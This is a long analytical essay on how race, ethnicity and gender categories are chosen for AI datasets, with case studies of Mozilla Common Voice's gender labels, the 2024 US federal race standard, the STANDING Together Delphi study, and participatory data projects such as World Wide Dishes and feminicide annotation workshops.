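Mozilla could have reduced the conflict by publishing two columns, one with each speaker's own description and one with a broad category for older software. Someone would still have to choose the broad category, but speakers could do that themselves on the form, as Queer in AI's respondents might for their ethnicity.

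Mozilla did not mention consulting contributors about these options in either of its announcements. On the forum, Mozilla Common Voice presented them as "upcoming changes" and offered to answer questions. By contrast, in the accent announcement, Mozilla thanked people who had attended the feedback sessions and completed the survey. Staff may have spoken to trans or non-binary contributors privately, and the reference to hurt suggests that some had complained. But the public evidence indicates that Mozilla chose the gender labels before telling contributors about them.

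### What happened to everyone who had chosen "other"

Existing "female" answers became "Female/Feminine", and "male" answers became "Male/Masculine". Mozilla reset every "other" answer to "No Information" because it did not want to assume why someone had chosen it. Contributors could then pick a new option in their profile settings.

Suppose Robin, the non-binary speaker from earlier, recorded 200 sentences in 2022 and chose "other". After the reset, Robin's recordings looked the same as those from someone who had skipped the question. Robin could fix this by logging in and choosing "Non-binary", but someone who had stopped contributing might never hear about the change.

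Few people seem to have come back to choose a new label. Before the reset, 33 English speakers had chosen "other" in just the validation and test portions of version 16.0. Two years after the reset, Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 11 transgender and 17 non-binary speakers in the whole English dataset, 28 in total. Some of the 33 may have chosen a different option or left the answer blank, but the more detailed labels have so far produced less information about speakers outside the two largest groups.

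Mozilla could have kept the old answer under a name such as "Other (before 2024)" without assuming what people meant by it. This would have made the data less tidy, and a few people might have been glad to see "other" disappear from their recordings, but Mozilla could have asked them.

### Sex, gender and trans status in one question

Mozilla acknowledges that sex and gender are different, and that its options are not mutually exclusive, since a person can be both transgender and female. But in the announcement, Mozilla tells people to choose "the tag" that feels right and calls the question a dropdown, which normally accepts one answer. Recordings in the published data also have a single gender label. The form therefore seems to allow only one choice, which falls short of Partnership on AI's baseline of letting people select several identities.

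A trans woman has to choose between "Female/Feminine" and "Transgender". If she chooses "Female/Feminine", nobody can use her recordings to check how well a system works for trans people. If she chooses "Transgender", a tester who compares women with men will leave her out. Trans men face a similar choice, and those who choose "Transgender" end up in the same group as trans women.

That group is of limited use for explaining speech errors. *Beyond the Binary* (Sanchez, Ross and Markl, 2024) points out that testosterone during puberty tends to make the vocal cords longer and thicker, which lowers the voice. This applies to most cisgender men (men who are not trans), some trans women, many trans men and many non-binary people. A "transgender" label does not show whether a speaker went through this change or has since trained their voice.

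Sanchez and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on sex or gender published between 2013 and 2023 at Interspeech, a leading speech research conference. Eighty-six did not distinguish sex from gender. The team criticises one study for describing its participants as "34 male, 35 female, 17 transgender", because it implies that trans women are not women. Common Voice's list has the same structure, though the team does not make that comparison. The team calls Common Voice's new options "a step in the right direction" and warns that any fixed list can exclude people.

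Separate questions about gender, trans status and physical influences on the voice would be clearer. But answering them all would reveal more about contributors whose voices are already public, so trans and intersex contributors should help decide whether the extra detail is worth the loss of privacy. Meta's list for Casual Conversations v2 at least distinguished trans men from trans women and included a text box.

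### Measuring errors with eight recordings

*Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) used gender labels from Common Voice and two other datasets to compare how well two speech recognition models, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, recognise women's and men's speech in 19 languages. The models often recognised one gender's speech better than the other's, but which one varied by language, dataset and model. On average, both models recognised women better in two of the three datasets.

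The team also found that pitch, loudness and speaking rate usually did not explain the gaps between women and men. A tester therefore can't rely on pitch as a substitute for asking people their gender, whereas a camera tester can measure skin colour instead of asking about race.

Only Common Voice had an "other" group, and only five languages had enough recordings from it to attempt a comparison. The team calculated the gap from men as:

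E = 100 × (error rate for "other" − error rate for men) / error rate for men

An E of 50 means the model made 50% more errors for the "other" group. For SeamlessM4T, E was 52.8 in Catalan, 38.7 in English, 17.2 in German and 11.4 in Spanish, and close to zero in French. Whisper's E was much lower in Catalan, at 4.7, but higher in German, at 37.2.

These figures come from very few people. The "other" group had 8 speakers in Catalan, 17 in German, 19 in French, 33 in English and 42 in Spanish. The number of recordings ranged from 86 in Spanish to 8 in Catalan, which is about 49 seconds of speech at the average recording length in the Catalan data.

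With only eight recordings in the "other" group, a few extra errors can create a large gap. Suppose each recording has ten words, and a model gets 10% of words wrong for men. If it gets eight of the 80 words wrong for the "other" group, the error rates are equal and E is 0. If background noise in one recording causes four more errors, the group's error rate rises to 15% and E becomes 50, close to the real result for SeamlessM4T.

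Statistical tests cannot make up for the missing speakers. Attanasio and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples, each containing 40% of the smaller group, and averaged the results. For Catalan, 40% is about three recordings. More draws make the average steadier, but they all come from the same eight people. The team describes this part of its work as exploratory and recognises that "other" may combine people with very different identities.

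Small samples can hide problems as well as exaggerate them. Suppose a model fails badly for one in ten non-binary speakers. A random sample of 17 non-binary speakers, the number in the English dataset in 2026, would have about a 17% chance (0.9 to the power of 17) of including nobody the model fails for. With 100 speakers, that chance would be practically zero. Testers normally use only a small part of the dataset, so they may have far fewer than 17.

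A few mistakes in the data can also dominate a small group's results. A contributor's post from 2026, *SpS. Questions and Problems in English Dataset*, lists recordings in other languages that had ended up in Common Voice's English collection of spontaneous speech. Eight of them, all in Japanese, came from one account labelled "intersex", and seven of those were reserved for testing. Someone testing an English speech recogniser on those recordings could easily conclude that it works badly for intersex people, when it had been given the wrong language.

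Combining transgender and non-binary speakers would make a larger group but would largely recreate the "other" category. Combining languages would also make the groups larger, although a model's errors in Catalan may be largely unrelated to its errors in German. The best solution is to recruit more speakers, but this requires persuading people to publish their voices with a label that could expose them.

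### The labels in 2026

Version 25.0 of the English dataset, from March 2026, has about 2.6 million recordings from 99,724 speakers. Mozilla has since released version 26.0, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*. Each recording in version 25.0 can have four optional labels about the speaker.

| Label | Possible answers | Who writes the options |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Ten-year bands, from teens to nineties | Mozilla |
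| Sex or gender | The six options from 2024 | Mozilla |
| Accent | A fixed list, free text or both | Mozilla for the list; the contributor for free text |
| Variant | Any that the language community has defined | The language community |

About 78% of speakers have no gender label, but they supplied only 39% of the recordings, so people who answer the question tend to record more. The number of speakers is approximate because several people sometimes record through one account, and people who do not log in get a new identity each time. The 11 "transgender speakers" may therefore be more or fewer than 11 people.

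The published summary leaves out some of the detail that contributors can now give. It has rows for the 16 fixed accents and "Other", but none for accents that people described themselves. "Other" has 1,651 speakers, more than Canadian English, and presumably includes at least some of the free-text answers. Intersex is the only gender option without a row in the gender table. The table's rows add up to 145 fewer recordings than the total with a stated gender, so the missing recordings may well be from people who chose intersex.

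Staff have refused to fill in missing labels with perceived ones. In the forum thread *Add Audio Gender Classifier on the Web App with lightweight CNN*, cTatu offered software that would guess whether each voice was male or female and let the contributor correct the guess. A staff member replied that Common Voice would not apply such a classifier to existing recordings because the speakers had not consented to it. Under the licence, other people can still do this to their own copies, though the staff member urged them to consider the ethics.

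Contributors' control over the labels still depends on which community they belong to. Mozilla Common Voice's *Datasets, a Public API and more coming in 2025* invites language communities to write the documents that describe their datasets, on the grounds that they know their languages best. These communities can also define variants of their languages. Trans, non-binary and intersex contributors know just as much about the gender question, but they are spread across well over a hundred languages, and Common Voice has no equivalent way for them to rewrite it.

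## Formal consultation and consensus panels: the US race standard and STANDING Together

Governments and medical researchers follow set procedures for agreeing on standards and usually publish how they reached a decision. Between 2022 and 2024 the US government consulted the public and tested questions to revise the race and ethnicity categories that its agencies must use. A research project called STANDING Together used the Delphi method, in which a panel votes anonymously over several rounds, to agree on recommendations for health datasets used in AI.

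### How officials revised the federal categories

The federal categories come from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued it in 1977, largely because agencies needed consistent data to enforce civil rights laws. It covers federal surveys, administrative forms and the civil rights reports that agencies collect from employers and other organisations. AI developers who build datasets from these records inherit the categories, although fairness researchers rarely copy the census list exactly.

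OMB had revised the directive only once before, in 1997. The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) describes the second revision, which had four stages:

1. In 2022 OMB set up a working group of staff from 35 federal bodies. Career officials from OMB and the Census Bureau led it.
2. The group drafted proposals. OMB published them in January 2023 and took comments for three months.
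3. The group revised its recommendations, using the comments and tests of the questions.
4. OMB made the final decision in March 2024.

Members of the public sent more than 20,000 comments. The working group scheduled 94 listening sessions of 30 minutes each with organisations, academics and anyone else who asked. About 3,350 people joined three online town halls, and just over 200 of them spoke. OMB also held a consultation with tribal leaders and members.

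The working group relied most on the 2015 National Content Test, in which the Census Bureau tested different questions on a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million households. The bureau then reinterviewed about 75,000 of them to learn how people understood the questions and preferred to identify.

Nobody outside the government had a vote, so the process counts as "consult" on the scale of participation, or "involve" for people who discussed the proposals in a listening session. But OMB published each proposal, the main objections, the group's recommendation and its own reasons, which is much more than most creators of AI datasets have done.

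OMB rejected some of the working group's recommendations. The working group wanted to let agencies choose which detailed groups to list under each broad category, but OMB imposed a common list so that data from different agencies would be comparable. The working group also wanted forms to include the line "Note, you may report more than one group". OMB left it out because a later test found that it considerably reduced the number of people who chose more than one, an effect that commenters were unlikely to have predicted from reading a draft form.

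The new standard has seven broad categories. It keeps six from the 1997 version (White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaska Native) and adds Middle Eastern or North African.

### The dispute over a single question

Before 2024, federal forms asked people whether they were Hispanic or Latino, then asked their race in a separate question. Many Latinos did not identify with any of the races listed. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race".

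The working group proposed a single question about "race and/or ethnicity", with Hispanic or Latino as one of the options and an instruction to select all that apply. In tests, far fewer Latinos chose "Some Other Race" on this form. Most commenters supported the change, including MALDEF (2023), a Latino civil rights organisation, which expected it to produce more accurate and complete data about Latinos.

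The Afro-Latino Coalition, a network of more than 40 organisations and 200 scholars, opposed listing "Latino" beside "Black", arguing that this implies Black people are not Latino, so people who are both may tick only one box. It gave the example of an employer that rejects qualified Afro-Latinos, hires white Latinos, and answers any complaint by pointing out that it hires Latinos.

Suppose 800 white Latinos and 200 Black Latinos apply to such an employer, which hires 320 of the first group (40%) and 20 of the second (10%). If its records show only that all 1,000 are Latino, their hiring rate is 34%, which passes the 80 percent rule if the employer hires 40% of everyone else. If all the Black Latinos tick both boxes, the gap is obvious. If only half of them do, the gap is still obvious, at 10% compared with about 37% for the other 900 Latinos. But at a small firm with ten Black Latino applicants,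 only five would then tick both boxes, which is too few to show much.

The coalition asked OMB to stop and test both formats with more Afro-Latinos. If OMB went ahead anyway, the coalition wanted it to:

- require an answer for both race and ethnicity
- rename the Black category "Black or African American or Afro/Black Latino"
- list Latin American nationalities, such as Dominican and Colombian, under the race categories
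- explain on the form that race means how other people see you, or "street race"

The last request would have produced an unusual label, a person's own report of how strangers perceive them. This could be very useful for studying discrimination, since it records perception without relying on an annotator's guess. UCLA's *Latino is Not a Race* (2024) makes the related criticism that OMB's questions ask about race and ethnicity without defining either.

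The evidence on whether the single question would reduce the count of Afro-Latinos was mixed. The 2015 test found no significant difference between the two formats, and a slightly higher estimate when the single question included detailed boxes and space to write. But when the working group interviewed people who had identified as both Black and Latino at recruitment, about half ticked only Hispanic or Latino on the single question.

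Latino Is Not Race's *Inadequacies with the Testing of OMB Proposal*, a campaign fact sheet, calls the 2015 test inconclusive. It criticizes the Census Bureau for testing the questions only by post and not following up with people who failed to reply, as it would in a real census. It also claims that the test left out the Northeast, where many Afro-Latinos live, though that is hard to reconcile with the test's nationally representative sample. Finally, it claims that the single question records a race for significantly fewer Latinos. That could be true without any fall in the number of Afro-Latinos counted, if the people who stopped giving a race would mostly have ticked "White" or "Some Other Race".

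The fact sheet also objects that the government's advisory committees had no Afro-Latino members. Such members could have asked for a larger Afro-Latino sample before the Census Bureau ran the test. By the time OMB invited comments in 2023, the main evidence was eight years old.

OMB adopted the single question, and a Latino who ticks only the Latino box has given a complete answer. OMB also prioritized research on how to encourage Afro-Latinos to tick both Latino and Black. Requiring everyone to give a race would have brought back the problem that 23 million people had with the old form. Renaming the Black category would not have caused that problem, but OMB kept almost all the existing category names so that new data would be comparable with old data.

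### What happens to an answer with two ticks

The old form collected more information about Afro-Latinos than most civil rights reports used. In those reports, agencies usually counted anyone who answered yes to the Hispanic question as Hispanic and ignored their race. They would have left José, the invented Black Dominican guest from the Airbnb example, out of their figures on Black people even though he had reported that he was Black.

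OMB now requires agencies to treat all seven categories equally within a table. If José ticks both boxes, an agency can report him in three ways:

- once among everyone who ticked "Black" and once among everyone who ticked "Hispanic or Latino"
- in a separate group for people who ticked those two boxes
- in one "Multiracial and/or Multiethnic" group with everyone else who ticked several boxes

The coalition feared the third method because it groups José with people who have nothing in common with him. OMB recognises that this method hides a lot of detail, and tells agencies to use one of the other methods as well. The 2024 revision may therefore make José less likely to report being Black, but make an agency more likely to count him as Black if he does. The second change could matter more to an AI developer testing a system on federal data.

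After the decision, three members of Congress who opposed it planned to look for a way to address it through legislation, according to Amsterdam News.

### Who is Middle Eastern or North African?

Under the 1997 standard, agencies classified people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa as White. OMB had considered the issue during that revision and left it for further research, because the public disagreed on whether language, geography or something else should define the group. In 2023, nearly all the comments on the subject supported a separate category. A few commenters objected, some because they knew people from the region who considered themselves White.

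Commenters disagreed more with the working group about who belonged in the Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category. Several wanted the form to mention Armenians, Somalis or Sudanese people. OMB turned to the 2015 test, in which people could tick more than one box and only some forms had a MENA box.

| Respondents | Choices without a MENA box | Choices with a MENA box |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian | White 90.8%; Some Other Race 9.6% | White 79.0%; MENA 12.6%; Some Other Race 9.3% |
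| Somali | Black 96.2% | Black 94.2%; Some Other Race 4.8%; MENA 0.0% |
| Sudanese | Black 98.4% | Black 87.2%; MENA 8.0% |

OMB did not add any of the three groups to its examples for MENA because most people in each group did not choose that category. It lists Somali under Black. Anyone can still select MENA, so an Armenian who considers herself Middle Eastern has an option she lacked before.

This was a reasonable way to settle the dispute because it gave weight to the choices of ordinary respondents, who may differ from the people and organisations that write to the government. But people's choices can depend on the examples beside each box. A Sudanese respondent might well tick MENA on a form that lists Sudan but not on one that lists only Lebanon and Iran. OMB's notice also omits the number of respondents, so it is hard to tell how reliable these percentages are.

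OMB changed how it chose the examples. In the January 2023 draft, the MENA category had six boxes, including Moroccan, for the two largest Arab nationalities from the Middle East, the two largest from North Africa and the two largest non-Arab nationalities. The final version used the six largest groups in the 2020 census, and an Iraqi box replaced the Moroccan one. If Samira moved from Belgium to the United States, she could tick MENA and write "Moroccan" or "Amazigh" on forms with a write-in space. On a form without one, she would tick "Another group".

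OMB chose the largest groups to improve precision and protect privacy. But this means people from small groups have to do more work to describe themselves, and agencies are less likely to publish results about them.

Someone also has to decide which category a written answer belongs in. OMB declined to publish a complete list matching every nationality to a category. The Census Bureau keeps its own code list for this and later asked the public how to classify detailed groups, as Coritz and Marks explain in *Census Bureau Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates*. Few developers of AI datasets consult anyone about this step, although it can move people between groups without any change to the form.

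Such decisions greatly affect the size of the group. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) estimate that this population numbered between 3.1 million and 5.2 million in 2024, depending on whether they counted by ancestry, race, language or a combination.

OMB postponed decisions where commenters disagreed and there was little research. Many people asked for a way to identify the descendants of people enslaved in the United States, but they disagreed about what to call the group. Some civil rights groups opposed adding this because they feared it would confuse people and reduce the count of Black Americans. OMB left the question for further study. This caution protects the data from hasty changes, but it favours groups that already have research to support their requests, and a small community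 can't easily pay for a national test.

### The standard in late 2026

The 2024 standard is still official policy, but the Trump administration has delayed and is reconsidering it. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that OMB has moved the deadline for agencies to comply from March to September 2029. OMB has also twice postponed the deadline for agencies to publish their plans for the change, which is now March 2027. Some agencies have already changed their forms.

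The Census Bureau, which had done most of the testing, announced in May 2026 that it would return to the old questions, which follow the 1997 standard, for the 2027 American Community Survey. This annual survey of a sample of households is the Bureau's largest. In April the Bureau had confirmed the opposite to a reporter, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026).

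Some conservatives object to the revision itself. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, argued in May 2026 that more detailed categories make it easier for governments to set racial targets and draw voting districts by race. Denice Ross, the government's chief data scientist under President Biden, defended the method behind the standard and told Talking Points Memo that it would "survive any review".

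In September the administration went further and proposed removing questions about race and ethnicity from the census, which has asked about race since 1790. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) calls race an example of "immaterial personal characteristics" that should not distort the count. The proposal would not remove these questions from the American Community Survey, according to Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), but that survey does not count the whole population, so it cannot replace the census as a benchmark.

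The bureau gave the public 30 days to comment, compared with three months in 2023. Emarat Al Youm's *لأول مرة منذ 236 عاماً.. غضب في أميركا* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report, reports more than 108,000 comments, about five times as many as OMB received on the 2024 standard. In both cases, officials could decide against the majority of commenters. Federal News Network's *Researchers and census advocates are raising concerns about proposed changes* (2026) still described the census changes as proposals on 10 November.

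A developer who uses federal data will therefore have to check which standard each dataset follows. Test results for a system might show MENA patients separately when one agency's records are used, but count them as White when another agency's records from the same year are used. If the developer combined the two datasets without noticing, the "White" group would include MENA patients from the second agency but not the first.

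### How the Delphi method works

In a Delphi study, organisers send a panel a list of proposals and ask each member to rate them without knowing how the others voted. They then report the results and comments anonymously, revise the proposals and ask for another vote. The University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society* describes the method as suited to topics on which people disagree strongly or have little evidence. Anonymity helps because a nurse or patient may find it hard to contradict a famous professor at a meeting.

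Suppose 100 panel members vote on whether every health dataset should state who recorded patients' ethnicity, and the organisers require 75% support. In the first round, 60 people vote in favour. Several of the others explain that old hospital records don't contain this information. The organisers add "where known" and ask again. This time 80 people support the proposal, and it passes.

Repeated voting can also raise the percentage in agreement without changing anyone's mind. If 70 of 100 people support a proposal and ten opponents stop taking part, support rises to 70 out of 90, or 78%.

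The make-up of the panel also matters. Suppose it has 80 professionals and 20 patients, and 72 of the professionals but only six of the patients vote in favour. The proposal passes with 78%, although most patients opposed it. Organisers can prevent this by requiring 75% support in each group, which would let patients as a group block a proposal.

### Who took part in STANDING Together

STANDING Together, an international project led by researchers in Birmingham, UK, addresses bias in the health data used to build and test AI. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how much care they needed. It underestimated how ill Black patients were because the health system had spent too little on them.

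The project team wrote the first draft after reviewing existing standards and surveying experts on health data. Participants then used a five-point scale to vote on whether to include each recommendation, and could comment on it.

| Stage | Participants | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Online round 1 | 194 | 30 draft recommendations |
| Online round 2 | 106 | 30 amended recommendations |
| Online round 3 | 71 | One recommendation added late |
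| Consensus meeting | 26 of 29 people invited | 32 recommendations, of which they kept 29 |

Before the meeting, the team also held a public consultation, interviewed people who create or use health datasets, and tested the draft on datasets about COVID-19, heart failure and breast screening. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed in some way. *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a later account, gives this as the number who voted, but only 194 people from 25 countries did.

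The second survey round had fewer than 60% as many respondents as the first. The team offered no payment or other reward, so people may simply have been too busy to take part. But people with strong views or an employer who supports the work are more likely to continue unpaid, and patients with poor health or insecure jobs are probably less likely to.

Two patients helped oversee the project as co-investigators, alongside a working group of experts. A separate committee of 12 patients and members of the public met every three months and used their own experience of health inequality to influence the project's scope and wording. The committee and the working group together approved the first long list of recommendations. This is close to "collaborate", since patients and the public influenced the draft before anyone voted on it.

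Patients and public representatives also voted, but the total of 194 combines them with professionals. The 14 people with formal roles would make up about 7% of first-round voters if they were the only patients and public representatives. The share may be higher, because the team also recruited through its website and social media. To make voting easier for people without technical training, the team provided audio recordings of the text, definitions of key terms and short videos explaining the concepts.

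### What the panel recommended about groups

STANDING Together made 29 recommendations. Some cover what dataset creators should document about the dataset's limitations and the people in it. The others are meant to help developers who use the dataset find and reduce bias against particular groups. STANDING Together did not produce a list of race or gender categories.

Alderman and colleagues warn against practices that are also common in fairness research, such as deleting small groups or merging them into "other". They add that a tester who looks at age and gender separately can miss a problem that affects only older women. They want developers to document such choices and test how they affect a system's performance for different groups, particularly those with worse health.

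A hospital in Brussels could therefore still record Samira as "Other", but it should be open about what the category hides. This resembles Mickel's form for explaining racial categories and has the same weakness, since a developer can disclose a poor choice without improving it. But Alderman and colleagues want readers to treat missing documentation as a limitation in itself, so a developer who omits awkward details should not look better than one who admits them.

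Recommendations about documentation were probably much easier to agree on than a list of labels would have been. People from 25 countries can all support explaining who counts as "Black", even if they define the word differently. A Delphi panel could vote on labels too, but it would work best within one country or community, where members would be discussing the same categories.

### A Delphi study with queer participants

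PARQAIR-MH, the mental health project that Sheppard and colleagues mention, proposed a Delphi study with queer participants. Anonymous voting could also let someone who is not openly queer take part without other panel members learning who they are. The organisers would still need to protect any contact details they collected to invite people to the next round.

A voting threshold could allow the majority of a panel to overrule small groups. If 95 of 100 members are not intersex and most of them see no need for an "intersex" label, the five intersex members cannot win a vote. They can try to persuade the others through the comments between rounds. Organisers could also restrict voting on each label to the people it describes, but somebody would then have to decide who qualifies, and participants would have to reveal more about themselves.

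### No citizens' assembly has chosen labels

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence and discuss an issue before making recommendations. No citizens' assembly, citizens' jury or similar body appears to have decided the labels for an AI dataset.

An ordinary assembly would have trouble representing the people most affected. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a randomly chosen assembly of 100 people has a 37% chance of including no one from that group. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, but the majority could still outvote those members on how to describe their own group.

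A panel of affected people chosen by lottery would suit this purpose better. Sony, for example, could randomly select 50 FHIBE participants, pay them to hear from statisticians and privacy experts, and ask them to redesign the ancestry and pronoun questions. Unlike Delphi panelists, they could talk to each other. They could also write the first draft, which people commenting on a federal standard cannot do. Sony would need to say beforehand whether it would adopt their questions or only consider them.

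## Practical difficulties: recruitment, labour, disagreement and control

Sony could hold a lottery among FHIBE participants because it already has their contact details. Most organisers have no such list, so they have to find people, persuade them to give up their time, deal with disagreements and decide what participants may change. The most detailed accounts of this work come from projects that labelled news reports, food or photographs of disabled people, but anyone trying to agree on race or gender categories would face similar problems.

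### Finding people to take part

Researchers usually recruit participants through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, according to *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), which examined 37 participatory AI projects. Other projects used personal contacts, social media or events, and several did not document how they recruited. The study also included interviews with five researchers about what their published papers had left out.

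All five relied heavily on people they already knew. Approaching strangers worked less well. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits and formed no partnerships. The non-profits may have been busy, but another interviewee suspected that silence can reflect mistrust, because people remember how a university has treated their community. That interviewee still contacted strangers regularly, because working only with familiar partners meant hearing from the same people with the same interests.

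Suppose a developer knows only one association in a community. In the whole community, 30% of people speak Tamazight at home, but only 5% of the association's members do. If the developer picks 12 members at random, there is a 54% chance that none of them speaks Tamazight at home, compared with about 1% if the 12 were picked at random from the whole community. A panel without Tamazight speakers might never discuss an "Amazigh" label, and the developer could mistake this for agreement that nobody needs one.

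Organisers also leave groups out knowingly. One interviewee did so because including the group would have required approvals and other arrangements that could have added years to the study. The interviewee regretted this and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Such a sample can help reveal that a label is offensive, since a single person can point this out, but it doesn't help in estimating how many people prefer one label to another.

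Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers document which contacts they used, who refused and what went wrong. A developer who publishes a list of ethnicity labels could do the same in a paragraph. The team interviewed no community groups, so it has little evidence of how those groups see their relationship with researchers. It also chose its interviewees from researchers it already knew of.

### The work behind 765 dishes

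World Wide Dishes is a food dataset built mostly by volunteers. Its organisers wanted to include cooking that is poorly documented online, particularly from Africa, and to test AI models on it. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset grew to 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages, by the end of April 2024. Twelve organisers and more than 170 ambassadors and contributors took part.

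| Role | Main work |
|---|---|
| Contributors | Describe dishes and comment on other people's entries |
| Ambassadors | Recruit contributors in their home region, translate, run chat groups, help with forms and check entries |
| Organisers | Build the website, clean the data and run the project, as well as acting as ambassadors |

Hall and colleagues report that ten of the organisers were each involved for between seven and 12 months, or 91 months in total. That is about one month for every eight dishes in the dataset. The organisers were presumably not working on it full-time, but the total gives some idea of how much effort a fairly small dataset can take.

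Much of this effort went into helping people contribute. Social media posts brought in fewer dishes than one ambassador had hoped, so she approached people individually. Contributors struggled to understand the consent form that a university ethics committee had approved. The organisers wrote a shorter version and explained terms such as "cookies". They had planned to communicate through mailing lists, but contributors asked for WhatsApp groups, and organisers ended up answering questions on their personal phones. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, network restrictions kept people off the website, so an ambassador entered their dishes for them.

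The project had no money to pay contributors. Some ambassadors felt uneasy about asking friends and relatives to work for nothing and became selective about whom they approached. Contributors also relied on people outside the official count, phoning mothers and grandmothers to ask how to prepare a dish or when people eat it. Contributors had uploaded pictures from the internet without permission to share them, and the organisers had to delete submissions whose origin they could not establish.

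In return, the project got more answers and better questions. Before collection began, people in focus groups suggested details that mattered in their own traditions, and the organisers added them to the form. The organisers say they would not have thought of many of the questions themselves, such as which utensils people use.

Participation was uneven. Nigeria had 22 contributors for 103 dishes, Algeria had four for 85, and the Philippines had one for 33. One well-informed person may be able to describe 33 Filipino dishes accurately, but could not say which ethnic labels Filipinos in general would accept. Ambassadors helped find some gaps. A Nigerian ambassador noticed that the dataset had little from the Hausa, one of the country's largest ethnic groups, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website.

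This account comes mainly from the written and recorded reflections of nine organisers. It describes contributors' experiences second-hand, and anyone who felt exploited may not have told the friend who recruited them. A panel that only had to agree on ten labels would need far less data entry, but it would still need people to translate, explain the consent form and win participants' trust.

### Disagreement about labels in three languages

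Activists, journalists and researchers faced a harder problem when they tried to agree on how to label news reports of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes the project, whose six organisers work in computer science, political economy and data studies. Five of them had collaborated for years with activists who record these killings. The organisers wanted to learn whether AI could help journalists report more responsibly, and were open to the possibility that it should have no role. Seventy-nine people from 35 countries took part.

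The labels mark good and bad reporting practices. None of them records the race or gender of an individual.

| What the label concerns | Examples |
|---|---|
| How a report portrays people | Blaming the victim; misgendering someone; excusing the killer; presenting a group as alien or "other" |
| How a report describes the event | Using the word "feminicide"; linking the killing to wider problems; explaining the legal process |

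The organisers wrote a first draft based on published reporting guidelines and one organiser's earlier research. Participants then worked on it in four stages.

| Stage | People | Pay per person |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop in Spanish, English and Portuguese, December 2024 | 50 | None |
| Spanish workshop, May 2025 | About 30 | $60, or $100 for leading a discussion |
| English workshop, July 2025 | 14 | $60, or $100 for leading a discussion |
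| Labelling articles at home, until October 2025 | 28 | $40 to $190 |

Translation caused trouble at the first workshop. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this became "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. After participants proposed changes, the organisers added a label for passive wording that hides the killer's responsibility and extended the task to photographs.

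The participants could not agree whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, partly because countries document crimes differently. Gao and colleagues gave up on a single scheme for all three languages and held separate workshops in Spanish and English, rather than take a majority vote or settle the matter themselves.

This worked better in Spanish. Most participants came from Latin America, and the organisers divided them into smaller groups by country or region. The Mexican group discussed an article that focused on the victim's work as an escort while describing the man first as a client and then as a banker. Participants argued that the draft had no good way to record this contrast. They proposed labels for stigma attached to a victim's occupation and for details that raise or lower a perpetrator's standing.

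The English workshop was smaller but more divided, with participants from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. They debated how to treat terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death", whereas the Spanish speakers were more concerned with following Latin American legal definitions of feminicide. An Egyptian participant warned that English-language reports from her region are usually more progressive than Arabic ones, so a dataset of English articles would be misleading. The English group found it much harder than the Spanish group to turn these points into a common scheme. The Spanish speakers' shared background is a plausible explanation, but one workshop in each language is too few to be sure.

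Gao and colleagues aim for "tactical consensus", a working agreement that is good enough for one purpose in one setting. Participants can accept it without believing that it is the only correct way to label an article. However, it makes results from different settings harder to compare. Suppose 40 of 100 reports in each language name the street where a woman died, and only the English scheme counts this as harmful. The English reports will appear to have 40 more faults, although journalists in both languages did the same thing. A researcher could compare only the labels that the schemes share, such as excessive attention to perpetrators, which both workshops wanted to record.

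Some conflicts remained when the labelling ended. There was no agreement on the question of location, the organisers were still discussing a second Portuguese workshop, and two participants offered to study disagreements in the finished labels. Gao and colleagues also suggest that annotators record their reasons and confidence so that later users can see where people differed.

Their participants shared feminist commitments, which the organisers say reduced friction. The Afro-Latino activists and the officials who disagreed over the US race question had less in common. People arguing about ethnicity labels also have a greater personal stake, since the result determines how others will count them.

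World Wide Dishes avoided many arguments over where a dish came from by letting contributors assign it to several countries, and 101 dishes were linked to more than one region. Letting people tick several ethnicity boxes only postpones the argument until testers have to decide how to group those people when reporting results.

### Annotators can alter categories that others have agreed

Even when everyone supports a set of categories, annotators may apply them differently. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker saw this among freelance and outsourced data workers whose instructions did not cover identity. If a client asks for "North African" faces without defining the term, annotators have to judge by the people they have met or seen in the media.

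The feminicide workshops show how a participant's background can affect a label. The Caribbean discussion group read a report that a man had killed a young woman in a poor Cuban settlement with "several machete blows". One participant, who compared the report with coverage in Chile, had marked the phrase as sensationalism. Another, speaking about Puerto Rico, where most such killings involve guns, argued that mentioning the machete also presents poor communities as violent in a particular way. The first participant was persuaded and suggested widening the definition of "othering" to include such details.

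In an ordinary annotation job, these two people would have worked separately. If a third annotator had also chosen "sensationalism", a majority vote would have removed the other interpretation, and the developer would probably have treated it as a mistake. Discussion takes longer, but it can reveal that a definition is incomplete.

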